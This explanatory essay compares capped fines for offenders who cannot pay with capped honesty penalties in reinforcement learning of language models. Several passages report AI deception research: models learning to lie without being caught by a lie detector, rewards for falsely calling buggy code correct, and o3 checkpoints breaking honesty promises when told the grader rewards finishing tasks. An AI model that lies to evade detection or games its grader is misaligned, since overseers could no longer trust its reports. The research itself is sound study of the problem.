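# Limited liability and capped penalties: fining offenders who cannot pay, and penalizing dishonest models in reinforcement learning

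## How penalties deter, and what happens when they are capped

Deterrence is the use of a threatened penalty to stop people from doing something. Economists have studied it formally since a 1968 article by Gary Becker, which revived ideas that Jeremy Bentham had developed in the eighteenth century. On their account, an offender compares the gain from an offence with the chance of getting caught and the size of the sanction. Money sanctions are weaker when the offender cannot pay them. If a court fines a company ten million and the company has only one million, the court can collect only one million. Limited liability is a ceiling on what a party can be made to pay, set either by its assets or by statute. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the sum for which it is liable.

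Penalties have a similar ceiling in the training of AI language models. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts the model towards those that score well. A developer who wants an honest model can give lies a bad score, but the training software limits how bad the score can get and how much it affects the model.

### Fines

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, set out the standard model. A person can commit a harmful act that brings a gain, g. The state catches offenders with some probability, q, and makes them pay a fine, f. The person is risk-neutral, which means that only the average outcome matters: a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 weighs the same as a certain loss of 100. The expected fine is then q times f, and the threat deters when

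g < q × f

The state cannot collect a fine larger than what the offender owns. Suppose an offender gains 500 from each offence. If the offender can pay 10,000, the state needs to catch more than 5% of offences to deter them, since 5% of 10,000 is 500. If the offender can pay only 1,000, the state needs to catch more than half. An offender who can pay only 400 comes out 100 ahead even when the state catches every offence, so no fine will deter them. Raising the statutory fine from 1,000 to a million changes nothing for someone who has only 1,000. Becker argues for the maximal fine, the largest that the state can collect, because it saves the cost of detection, but the offender's wealth still limits that fine.

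In the example, the offender keeps the gain. Polinsky and Shavell assume the same for simplicity, and the assumption fits cases like theirs, in which a person takes food from a cabin in the wilderness and eats it. If the 500 is cash that a court can seize, the offender with 400 can pay up to 900, and a detection probability above about 56% is enough to deter the offense.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, point out that mistakenly fining innocent people weakens deterrence, as letting off the guilty does, because it reduces the difference between the expected fines for offending and complying. If offenders pay a fine of 1,000 half the time and innocent people pay it a tenth of the time, offending adds 400 to the expected fine, instead of the 500 it would add if innocent people were never fined.

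People sometimes treat a fine as a price that buys permission, rather than just a cost. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a daycare study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which parents saw a fine for late pickups this way, and the fine led to more of them.

### Rewards, advantages and updates

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn a piece of text into probabilities for what comes next. Software samples words from those probabilities, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form of the training loop, which samples answers to a prompt, gives each answer a number called the reward, and adjusts the parameters so that answers with higher rewards become more likely. The reward may come from a program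 that checks the answer or from a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict a score.

A reward means little alone. A score of 0.9 is good on a question where most answers earn 0.2 and poor where most earn 1. Training methods therefore subtract a baseline, a typical reward for that prompt, and work with what is left, which is called the advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, gives the update as a product:

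change in parameters ∝ advantage × ∇ log (probability of the answer)

The second factor, a gradient, is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. A positive advantage moves them in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the particular answer makes the update less noisy without changing its average.

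Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline for each. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use the example of eight attempts at one maths problem. If some are right and some wrong, the right ones get positive advantages and the wrong ones negative. If all eight get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. So when all eight answers are lies and the trainer catches every one, they all get the same bad reward and the penalty has no effect, whatever its size.

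Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, omit this division and use mean-centring, which subtracts the group's average from each reward. The arithmetic below does the same.

### Penalizing a lie

A caught lie receives a reward of −F, where F is the honesty penalty. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) set the rewards for an experiment in which raters prefer a pleasing lie if they do not notice it. A truthful answer was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a caught lie −1, so F was 1. They labeled training data with these values and trained a reward model on the labels. Suppose instead that a trainer applies the values directly to a group of eight answers, four truthful and four lies, and catches half the lies. The average reward is then 0.75.

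| Answer | Number in the group | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4 | +1 | +0.25 |
| Lie, not caught | 2 | +2 | +1.25 |
| Lie, caught | 2 | −1 | −1.75 |

The update makes the caught lies less likely and the uncaught ones more likely. Lies score 0.5 on average and the truth scores 1, so the update discourages lying overall, provided that an update against one lie also makes others less likely. That isn't guaranteed, and Cundy and Gleave say that under their payoffs the best-scoring behaviour is still to lie without being detected.

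The table also shows that a caught liar in this scheme loses the 2 and incurs the penalty, whereas a fined offender in the basic model keeps the gain.

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector is a small statistical classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text) to estimate whether an answer is deceptive. Its true positive rate, which corresponds to q, is the share of lies it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of honest answers it flags by mistake, which corresponds to fining the innocent. Lowering the threshold for flagging an answer raises both rates. As Cundy and Gleave raised the permitted false positive rate from 0 to 25%, the true positive rate rose from about 35% to 99.8%.

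A checker examines the answer itself, but it cannot verify every answer. Bottman and Oblomkov give the example of a model that must judge whether a program is correct. If the model answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm it. Tests cannot confirm "correct", because passing them does not prove that a program has no bugs. If the reward relies on tests, the model will be rewarded for answering "correct" on every buggy program whose bug the tests miss. For those programs q is zero, so q times any penalty is also zero.

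### What counts as a lie

Here, a false statement is a lie if the model has the information to know it is false, and an honest mistake otherwise.

An item from Cundy and Gleave's dataset shows the difference between a lie and a mistake. The instructions to an app's assistant include a log entry recording that the app recommended age-inappropriate content to under-age users on 1 September. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently, the assistant lies by answering no. The same answer would be a mistake if the log entry were removed and the assistant had no other knowledge of the incident.

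Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only when earlier text in the conversation directly contradicts it. This is narrow, but it avoids argument about what a model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, go further and accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

- the conversation contains clear evidence for it;
- the model says it once the pressure or incentive to say otherwise is gone;
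- the model did well on training material that it could not have done well on without absorbing it.

Each of these is a reasonable test of whether the model had the information. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues would also count a true statement that the model believes to be false, which the working definition excludes.

Neither of these definitions requires an intention to deceive. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does, defining a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is made so that the listener will accept it as true. The benchmark builds the intention into its test scenarios and does not check for it in each answer. A trainer who scores answers automatically has no dependable test for intent either, which is a good reason to leave intent out of the definition.

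Honesty and accuracy differ by definition, and they can also diverge in practice. Among 27 models available in early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

In reinforcement learning, a checker that compares answers with an answer key cannot distinguish lies from mistakes, so the penalty applies to both. The model can then avoid the penalty by abstaining (answering "I don't know"). Some abstention is welcome, but if the model starts abstaining on questions it would have answered correctly, the penalty has caused over-deterrence, meaning that it discourages acceptable behaviour.

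### Where the comparison holds, and a warning about it

An offender's assets cap the fine they can pay, and the training pipeline caps the penalty for dishonesty. If a trainer assigns −100 to a caught lie but the software clips rewards at a minimum of −1, the lie scores −1. A grader that uses a scale from 1 to 5 cannot record −100 at all, and dividing rewards by their spread can shrink a large penalty even after it has passed every other limit. The effective penalty is whatever still affects behaviour after these steps. A stated penalty of −100 under a clip at −1 is like a fine of a million on someone who has 1,000. However, engineers can rewrite the clip, whereas the state cannot make an offender richer by passing a law.

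The comparison between a model and an offender can mislead, because a model in training has no stock of reward to lose and need not know that there is a penalty. The training process uses reward to select parameters, and the model need never see it. Sam Ringer's 2022 essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* illustrates this with dogs. Reinforcement learning is usually pictured as a dog that sits because it wants a biscuit. Ringer instead describes a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. Eventually the breeder has dogs that sit, though no dog has ever had a biscuit. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* had argued much the same earlier that year, saying that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

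A penalty in training affects a model through answers the model has actually produced, so it cannot discourage a lie that never appears among the sampled answers. A statute, by contrast, can deter someone who has never offended and has only heard about the fine. Clay and colleagues showed an equivalent effect with rewards. They trained models to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded them only for getting it right. A model that already produced the line about 3.5% of the time learned it after some 40 steps without progress, and a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. The researchers did not test penalties, but the update works the same way for both.

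A penalty described in the instructions to a model that has finished training is a separate case, because it is only part of the text the model reads and does not change the model's weights.

Some models seem to act on beliefs about how they are scored. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) worked with intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run aimed at capabilities and without safety training. They further trained copies on invented documents about what the automated grader rewards, then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40%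 and 24%. The researchers planted these beliefs, and a model with safety training might behave differently. Still, a belief about the grader was enough to change how often the late version broke its promise, which makes that version much more like Becker's offender than like Ringer's dogs.

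## Working out what a capped fine can deter

The state chooses both the size of a fine and the chance that an offender will have to pay it, and some combinations cost far less than others while deterring the same people. The argument for very large fines starts from this difference in cost, but it is weaker when offenders have little money.

### Trading detection for larger fines

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of the 1968 article, treats a fine as a transfer. The rest of society receives what the offender loses, so a fine costs society almost nothing beyond the cost of collecting it. But catching offenders is expensive. For seven major felonies in the United States in 1965, public spending on police and courts averaged about $500 per reported offence and about $2,000 per person arrested.

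A risk-neutral offender cares only about the expected fine, q × f. If the state halves q and doubles f, the same people offend and do the same harm, but the state spends less on detection. The state can repeat this step indefinitely, so Becker concludes that it should push the probability of detection close to zero and raise the fine to match.

Suppose a town has 1,000 people, each with one chance to commit an offence that does 800 of harm. Their gains are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, so an expected fine of 750 deters 750 of them. Each percentage point of detection costs the town 5,000. If the fine is 1,000, the town must catch 75% of offenders to reach that expected fine, which costs 375,000. Raising the fine to 10,000 cuts the required detection rate to 7.5% and the cost to 37,500.

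The saving stops when the fine reaches the offenders' wealth. If everyone in the town owns 10,000 and the council raises the fine to 100,000 while cutting detection to 0.75%, a caught offender still loses only 10,000. The expected fine falls from 750 to 75, and the number of offences rises from 250 to 925.

Becker did not formally consider a limit on fines. In their 2005 survey, Polinsky and Shavell trace that step to two works from 1979, one by Carr-Hill and Stern and one of their own. Both pairs observed that, by Becker's reasoning, the best fine equals its upper bound. Suppose the best fine were f, an amount below the offender's wealth, y. The state could raise the fine to y and lower the probability of detection from q to q × f/y. The expected fine would not change, so neither would anyone's behaviour, but the state would spend less on detection. A fine below y therefore cannot have been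 the best one.

Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very large, even if the fine is well below what the offender can pay. A larger fine then makes convictions harder to get, so the state has to spend more to achieve the same q.

### Why the best policy leaves some offences undeterred

Once the fine is at its maximum, the state can add deterrence only by paying for more detection. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, worked out how much it should buy. One might expect the answer to be enough to make the expected fine equal the harm, h, so that people offend only when they gain more than others lose. They found that the state should stop short of that point. At the best policy,

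(h − q × y) × (extra people deterred by a small rise in q) = (cost of that rise in q)

The bracket on the left is the net harm done by the person the fine only just deters, since that person's gain equals the expected fine. The cost on the right is positive, so the net harm must be positive too, which means q × y is less than h.

In the town, one more percentage point of detection costs 5,000, raises the expected fine by 100 and deters another 100 people. That is 50 per person, so more detection is worth paying for only while the next person deterred would do more than 50 of net harm. The town should stop at an expected fine of 750. Raising it to 800 would take another half point of detection, which costs 2,500. This would deter 50 people with gains between 750 and 800, preventing only about 1,250 in net harm.

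When the cap is lower, each percentage point of detection deters fewer people. If everyone owns 1,000, an extra percentage point raises the expected fine by 10 and deters ten people, at a cost of 500 each. The town should then stop increasing detection once the expected fine reaches 300. Of the 700 people who still offend, about 500 do more harm than they gain.

| Wealth of each person | Best detection rate | Expected fine |
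|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.5% | 750 |
| 2,000 | 27.5% | 550 |
| 1,250 | 32% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| 700 | 12% | 86 |
| 625 or less | 0 | 0 |

Becker's trade suggests that the state should make up for smaller fines with more detection, and it should do so in the top three rows. Below a wealth of 1,250, it should spend less on detection as fines shrink. Garoupa (2000), in *Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, proved that this can happen whenever the cap leaves offenders heavily under-deterred. Catching someone who can pay almost nothing adds little deterrence, so the money is better spent elsewhere. When gains are spread evenly, as in the town, Garoupa's formula puts the turning point at an expected fine of half the harm. A low cap can therefore weaken deterrence both by limiting the fine and by reducing how much detection is worth paying for.

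Polinsky and Shavell give two exceptions. If every offender's gain is smaller than the harm, the state may do best to deter everyone. In the town with wealth of 10,000, a detection rate of 7% would deter everyone if the largest gain were 700. The result might also reverse if enforcement costs rise with the number of offenders.

The argument also counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society. That is reasonable for a driver who parks illegally in an emergency, but much less so for a thief. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that some writers object to counting such gains, and that excluding them would call for more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence. In the town with wealth of 10,000, each person deterred would then save the full 800, so the council should raise detection to 10% and deter everyone. The cut-off would remain at 625, because with wealth below that, a percentage point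 of detection costs more than all the harm it prevents.

The state often cannot tell rich offenders from poor ones until it has caught them, so everyone faces the same detection rate q. Polinsky and Shavell show that the state should take everything from the poorer offenders and fine the richer ones more, though not necessarily everything they own. Suppose the harm is 800 and the detection rate is 20%. An offender who owns 1,000 faces an expected fine of 200 even if the state takes all of it. The state can fine a richer offender 4,000, which raises the expected fine to 800, and has no reason to go higher because that equals the harm.

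A cap also means that all offences above a certain level of harm carry the same fine. In their dictionary entry, Polinsky and Shavell explain that when the same patrol detects many kinds of offence at the same rate, the best fine for each is h/q, the harm divided by the probability of detection, up to the maximum fine. With a detection rate of 10% and wealth of 10,000, the fine reaches the maximum at a harm of 1,000. If a firm has decided to release enough of a pollutant to do 1,000 of harm, the fine gives it no reason to avoid doing 5,000.

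### Offenders who dislike risk

So far we have assumed that offenders are risk-neutral. A risk-averse person would rather lose 100 for certain than take a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000, so a large, unlikely fine hurts them more than a certain fine of the same average amount. Polinsky and Shavell count this extra burden on people who offend anyway as a loss to society, and conclude that the best fine may be well below the maximum. Becker had instead concluded that risk aversion strengthens the case for rare, heavy fines because they deter more people. His measure of social loss sets the cost of a fine at zero, so it leaves out the burden of risk.

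The objection holds even for acts that nobody should commit. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, gives an example in which everyone owns 12 and the offence causes harm of 1. Nine people in ten would gain 0.1 from it and the tenth would gain 1. The best policy is a fine of 9.84 with a detection probability of 0.6%, which deters the nine. The state could collect about 11.9, and a larger fine would save a little on detection, but the tenth person offends regardless and would bear more risk. Kaplow also observes that most actual fines are far below what violators own. Risk aversion is unlikely to explain the smallest of them, because a slight increase in a very small fine adds hardly any risk.

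Some offenders may like risk. Becker infers this from studies of American states in which the number of felonies usually depended more on the probability of conviction than on the size of the punishment. The state should not reduce the probability of detection towards zero for such offenders, however wealthy they are.

### Accidents and the choice of care

Much harm is accidental, and the person who causes it has chosen how careful to be. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what a cap on payment does to that choice. The model has four parts:

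- x, the care an injurer takes, measured by its cost in money or effort;
- p(x), the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, though by less with each further unit;
- L, the loss if an accident happens;
- y, the injurer's assets, which are less than L.

The efficient level of care, x*, minimizes x + p(x) × L, the cost of care plus the expected loss. Beyond x*, further care would cost more than the expected loss it prevents.

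Shavell compares strict liability with the negligence rule. Under strict liability, an injurer owes L for every accident they cause, however careful they were. Under the negligence rule, they owe L only if they took less than the legally required level of care, which Shavell sets at x*. The court can collect no more than y under either rule.

A risk-neutral injurer under strict liability minimizes x + p(x) × y, with assets in place of the loss. Efficient care continues until the last unit spent on it reduces the expected loss by one unit. This injurer stops earlier, when the last unit reduces their own expected payment by one unit. In symbols, where p′(x) is the rate at which the accident probability changes with care (a negative number):

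efficient care: −p′(x) × L = 1

care under strict liability: −p′(x) × y = 1

Shavell's Proposition 1 describes how injurers' assets affect the care they take. Under strict liability, injurers with very few assets take no care, because even the first unit of care would save them less than it costs. Above some level of assets, they take care, and they take more the more they own. Under negligence, injurers with few assets ignore the standard and behave as they would under strict liability. At a certain level of assets, their care jumps to the efficient level. That level of assets is below L, and injurers at that level would take less care under strict liability.

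### A worked example

Suppose the loss is 100,000 and the accident probability is

p(x) = 0.1 × e^(−x/2000)

With no care, an accident happens 10% of the time, and each 2,000 spent on care cuts the probability by about 63%. Because −p′(x) equals p(x)/2,000, it is efficient to add care until the expected loss, p(x) × 100,000, falls to 2,000. The accident probability is then 2%, which requires spending 2,000 × ln 5, or about 3,219, on care. Together, care and expected loss total about 5,219, compared with an expected loss of 10,000 with no care.

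An injurer under strict liability keeps adding care only until their expected payment, p(x) × y, falls to 2,000. With assets of 30,000, they stop when the accident probability is 6.7%, at care of 2,000 × ln 1.5, or about 811. With assets of 20,000 or less, the expected payment is at most 2,000 before they take any care, so they take none.

Under negligence, an injurer who meets the standard spends 3,219 on care and owes nothing. One who ignores it takes the same care as under strict liability and, if they own at least 20,000, also expects to pay 2,000 in damages. The injurer with 30,000 ignores the standard because doing so costs 811 + 2,000 = 2,811, which is less than 3,219. The two costs are equal at assets of about 36,800, and injurers with at least that much take efficient care.

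| Assets | Care, strict liability | Accident probability | Care, negligence | Accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 30,000 | 811 | 6.7% | 811 | 6.7% |
| 36,800 | 1,220 | 5.4% | 3,219 | 2% |
| 50,000 | 1,833 | 4% | 3,219 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 3,219 | 2% | 3,219 | 2% |

So an injurer takes full care under negligence if they can pay just over a third of the loss, but under strict liability only if they can pay all of it.

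### Why an all-or-nothing standard gets more from the same assets

For example, an injurer with assets of 40,000 takes care costing 1,386 under strict liability, which leaves a 5% chance of an accident. Efficient care would cost another 1,833 and lower that chance to 2%. This would reduce their expected liability by only 1,200 (three percentage points of 40,000), so they don't take the extra care. Under negligence, efficient care removes their liability entirely. The extra care then saves them 2,000 (5% of 40,000), so they take it.

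The maximum payment is the same under both rules. Under strict liability, careful injurers also pay when they cause harm, so extra care only lowers their chance of paying. Under negligence, an injurer who meets the standard pays nothing, so meeting it removes the entire expected payment. Shavell calls this the sharpness of the incentive. It also explains why injurers switch to meeting the standard before their assets reach L. An injurer who owns exactly L strictly prefers to meet the standard, because doing so saves at least the 2,000 they would expect to pay at efficient care under strict liability, and the saving is still large enough to persuade a somewhat poorer injurer.

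Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, describe the same effect as two competing subsidies from victims to injurers. Careless injurers with limited assets pay for only part of the harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, careful injurers pay for none of it, which gives injurers a reason to take care.

The advantage of negligence depends on how courts treat causation. A careless driver may be able to escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan add this defence to the model in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. The injurer with 40,000 and an accident probability of 5% now pays only for the extra three percentage points that carelessness causes. Meeting the standard therefore saves 1,200, as under strict liability, and the injurer goes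 back to care of 1,386. In this standard version of the model, the advantage of negligence disappears, although the earlier paper by Dari Mattiacci and de Geest had said that it would survive such questions of causation. In practice, the result would depend on how often injurers can prove that their carelessness made no difference.

Negligence is also harder for courts to apply. Under strict liability, the court needs to measure the harm. Under a fault standard, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, it must also work out what proper behaviour would have been and whether the defendant met that standard. If courts make mistakes about this, people will often take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault.

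### Too little care and too much activity

Shavell uses the example of an electric utility with assets of a hundred million that is considering a nuclear plant which could cause losses in the billions. Because the utility cannot pay more than its assets, it may take too little care, by spending too little on safety, and may also engage in too much activity, by building a plant that it should not build at all.

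In the worked example, the activity is worth doing only if its benefit to the injurer exceeds 5,219, the cost of efficient care plus the expected loss that remains. Under strict liability, an injurer with assets of 30,000 counts only 2,811 of cost and goes ahead whenever the benefit is greater than that. If the benefit is 4,000, the injurer gains 1,189. But their care and the expected loss add up to about 7,478, so society as a whole is 3,478 worse off. Even if this injurer were made to take efficient care, society would still be 1,219 worse off than without the activity.

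Negligence does not solve this problem, and can make it slightly worse. Under negligence, an injurer with assets of 50,000 takes efficient care, so owes nothing, and goes ahead whenever the benefit exceeds 3,219. Under strict liability, the same injurer would need a benefit of more than 3,833. Limited assets cause the problem under strict liability, but under negligence even an injurer who could pay in full goes ahead too often, because victims bear the 2,000 of expected loss that remains after proper care.

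### Being unable to pay and escaping detection

Penalties can also fail because nobody makes the injurer pay. The victim may not know who caused the harm, may find the claim too small to pursue, or may sue too late. J. S. Summers studied both kinds of failure in his 1983 article "The Case of the Disappearing Defendant". He and Shavell used "disappearing" and "judgment-proof" more or less interchangeably, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate the two. A chance of escaping liability reduces every expected payment by the same proportion, whereas limited assets cap large payments at a fixed maximum and leave smaller ones unchanged.

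In Shavell's model, a chance of escaping liability has the same effect on care as limited assets. An injurer who could pay the full 100,000, but whom courts hold liable only 30% of the time, minimizes x + 0.3 × p(x) × 100,000. This equals x + p(x) × 30,000, so the injurer spends the same 811 on care as someone who is always held liable but owns only 30,000.

The two cases call for different remedies, however. Dividing the damages by 0.3 restores efficient care in the first case if the injurer can pay 333,333, but multiplying the damages has no effect in the second. Both problems can occur at once in training, where a trainer can compensate for missed lies by raising the penalty only until it reaches the clip.

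The two failures also compound. If courts hold an injurer with assets of 30,000 liable half the time, the injurer behaves like one with assets of 15,000 who is always held liable, and takes no care.

The equivalence fails when care reduces the harm from an accident but not its probability, as wearing a seat belt does. Suppose the probability is always 10%, and care of x reduces the harm from 100,000 to 100,000 × e^(−x/2000). Expected losses and the efficient level of care are the same as before, and efficient care now reduces the harm to 20,000. An injurer who escapes liability 70% of the time still chooses a care level of 811. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that an injurer with limited assets instead takes either efficient care or none.

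Their formula puts the dividing line in this example at assets of about 52,200. An injurer with 50,000 could pay for 20,000 of harm, but taking care would cost 3,219 plus an expected 2,000 in damages, or 5,219 in total. Taking no care and losing everything one time in ten costs 5,000. Injurers have no reason to take a moderate amount of care, because reducing the harm slightly saves them nothing when it still exceeds what they own. A negligence rule again helps, lowering the line to about 32,200, and in this version Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that the causation defence does not remove this benefit.

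A cap can distort the balance between precautions that make an accident less likely and precautions that reduce its harm, if an injurer can take both. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest describe a shipowner who can buy navigation equipment to avoid a wreck and lifeboats to limit the harm from one. With assets in a middle range, the owner buys no lifeboats, because a wreck would cost the owner everything with or without them. For the same reason, the owner may buy more navigation equipment than is efficient.

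Shavell's model also assumes that spending on care leaves the injurer's assets intact. That fits care that consists of effort and attention, and it fits a cap set by statute, such as the limits on liability for oil spills in American law. It does not fit a small firm that buys safety equipment with the same money that would compensate its victims. If an accident happened, the firm would lose that money anyway, so it has reason to spend more on care. With assets of 30,000, it spends about 884, compared with 811 under Shavell's assumption. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan cite a 1990 proof by T. R. Beard that some injurers in this position take more care than is efficient. In the worked example the excess is tiny. A firm with about 103,200 spends 3,258, when the efficient amount is 3,219.

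## Choosing a legal remedy when the offender cannot pay

A bigger fine has no effect on someone who already can't pay more, so the law needs another remedy. It can make someone with more money responsible for paying, keep poorer injurers out of a dangerous activity, require precautions directly, or send offenders to prison. How well several of these remedies work depends on whether anyone can observe how careful the injurer is.

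### Compulsory insurance

Most American states require car owners to buy liability insurance, which people with few assets have little reason to buy voluntarily. As Shavell pointed out in 1986, someone who has $30,000 and insures against a $100,000 loss spends 70% of the premium covering damages they would never have had to pay.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, analyses the usual form of the requirement, in which an injurer's cover and remaining assets must together reach a set amount. Suppose that amount is 100,000 for the injurer with 30,000 in the worked example. If the insurer can observe the injurer's care, it will charge less when the injurer takes more. More care then reduces both the premium and the chance of losing the remaining assets, so the injurer acts as if the whole 100,000 were at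 stake and takes the efficient care of 3,219. The premium is about 1,430.

If the insurer cannot observe how careful the injurer is, the insurance requirement makes accidents more likely. The premium is the same regardless of care, and paying it leaves the injurer with less to lose. In the example, the injurer pays about 6,500 for cover and has about 23,500 left. Their care falls from 811 without insurance to about 320, which raises the probability of an accident from 6.7% to 8.5%. Wealthier injurers also have reason to be careless, because the insurer pays most of a bill they could have paid themselves.

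Insurers can see some kinds of care much more easily than others. Shavell's 1986 article contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can check with little effort, with how well a utility trains the operators of its nuclear plant.

Even when the insurer cannot observe how much care the injurer takes, insurance improves the injurer's decision about whether to engage in an activity. The uninsured injurer goes ahead with any activity whose benefit exceeds 2,811. With compulsory insurance and unobserved care, the injurer goes ahead only if the benefit exceeds about 8,840, which is the full cost of the activity at the low level of care this injurer takes. The injurer therefore no longer undertakes the activity worth 4,000, which made society worse off in the earlier example.

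Some people cannot afford the premium for full cover. If drivers take efficient care, it costs 2,000, so someone who owns 1,500 cannot buy it, even if driving is worth 7,000 to them and they ought to drive. Shavell concludes that the best level of required cover may be well below the full loss. The problem is smaller for firms because their gains are in money, and they may be able to borrow against those gains to pay the premium.

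The opposite policy is to ban liability insurance. A risk-averse injurer who cannot insure may take more care, because their own assets are at stake. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for this reason, and American law does not allow people to insure against criminal fines.

### Minimum assets and bonds

The state can also refuse entry to anyone who owns less than a set amount. This excludes the people who would take the least care and have the least reason to stay out voluntarily, but it does not change how much care the others take.

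A minimum asset requirement also keeps out people who should take part. Shavell's 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring assets of $2 million would exclude owners who were willing to pay the $100,000 and might have run the plant fairly safely. The best asset requirement is always lower than the possible loss, because someone whose assets fall just short of the loss already has nearly the right incentives, and excluding them does more harm than good.

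Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement always beats the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care. If they can't, either requirement may be better, and his 2005 paper gives an example of each.

In the first, an activity has a one-in-ten chance of doing 100 of harm, regardless of precautions. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and the rest would gain 15, so only the second group should take part, because the expected harm is 10. An asset requirement has to be 50 to discourage the people who would gain 5, since a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 offsets that gain. But it also excludes everyone with less than 50 who would gain 15. Compulsory insurance for the full 100 costs 10, which discourages the same people and excludes only those who cannot pay 10.

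In the second example, half the people own 20 and half own 50, and spending 2.49 on care reduces the chance of causing 100 of harm from 15% to 10%. People who own 50 will take care, because it saves them 2.50 in expected payments. People who own 20 will not, and their activity does more harm than good. An asset requirement of 50 excludes the people with 20 and does not change anyone else's behaviour. An insurance requirement strict enough to discourage the people with 20 would also force the people with 50 to buy cover. After paying the premium, the people with 50 would have less to lose, and care would no longer be worth 2.49 to them. The example shows that insurance can be the worse choice, but it is little evidence of how often this happens, because it depends on care saving people with 50 only 0.01 more than they spend on it.

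A bond is a narrower version of an asset requirement. The firm puts up money, or a guarantor's promise to pay, and the state can claim it if the firm leaves damage behind. American states require bonds from oil and gas companies to ensure that they plug their wells, but the amounts are often too small. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with what 13 state agencies had spent on plugging abandoned wells, and found that the bonds would not cover the average cost in 11 of them. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* estimates that cleaning up the wells in the 15 states that account for nearly all American production would cost $151.3 billion if government had to do it, and that the money set aside is less than 2% of that. When plugging its wells would cost a company far more than losing its bond, the company has a good reason to abandon them.

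### Liability for parents, lenders and employers

Courts can make a richer party pay for harm the injurer did, such as an employer for its workers or a parent company for its subsidiaries. This puts both parties' assets at risk, so together they are less likely to take on an activity that costs more than it is worth. If the richer party can see what the injurer is doing, it will also insist on precautions, which improves care. Shavell notes the similarity to insurance, since an insurer also has money and becomes liable for the injurer's accidents.

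*Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) shows that it matters how a regulator divides a fine between a firm and the worker or contractor it hires, unless the firm makes sure that the contractor can pay. Economists once thought that the division made no difference, because the two could reallocate the cost in their contract. But without the firm's guarantee, any part of the fine that the contractor cannot pay goes uncollected. Suppose the fine is 100,000 and the contractor owns 20,000. The two parties together lose 20,000 if the regulator fines the contractor, but 100,000 if it fines the firm and the firm can pay. Pommey finds that prevention effort falls as the contractor's share of the fine rises, so a regulator who wants as few accidents as possible should put the whole fine on the firm.

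This changes when both parties do the risky work and either might be unable to pay. If the regulator targets one partner, the two can arrange for the other to receive the profits after an accident, so the regulator can collect little. Splitting the fine almost equally works best, with somewhat more on the partner who is likely to be richer. Fining only the hiring firm can also lead to too much care if the contractor has most of the bargaining power. Pommey recommends a lower total fine in that case.

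### When injurers make themselves unable to pay

The discussion so far has treated an injurer's assets as fixed, but people can arrange their affairs so that a court can take little from them. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, describe how New York taxi owners did this in the 1990s. An owner's most valuable asset was the medallion, a licence then worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed heavily against their medallions, so a victim who tried to seize one found that most of its value already belonged to a lender. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with two or three medallions each.

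Borrowing protects the medallion because a secured lender is paid before accident victims. Che and Spier show that paying victims before the lender can lead to more accidents.

In their example, an owner borrows 300 to buy a medallion that keeps its value, and will earn 200 from the business. An accident would cause 1,000 in harm. The owner can reduce the chance of an accident from 20% to 10% through effort that costs 18, and will do so if an accident would cost them personally more than 180.

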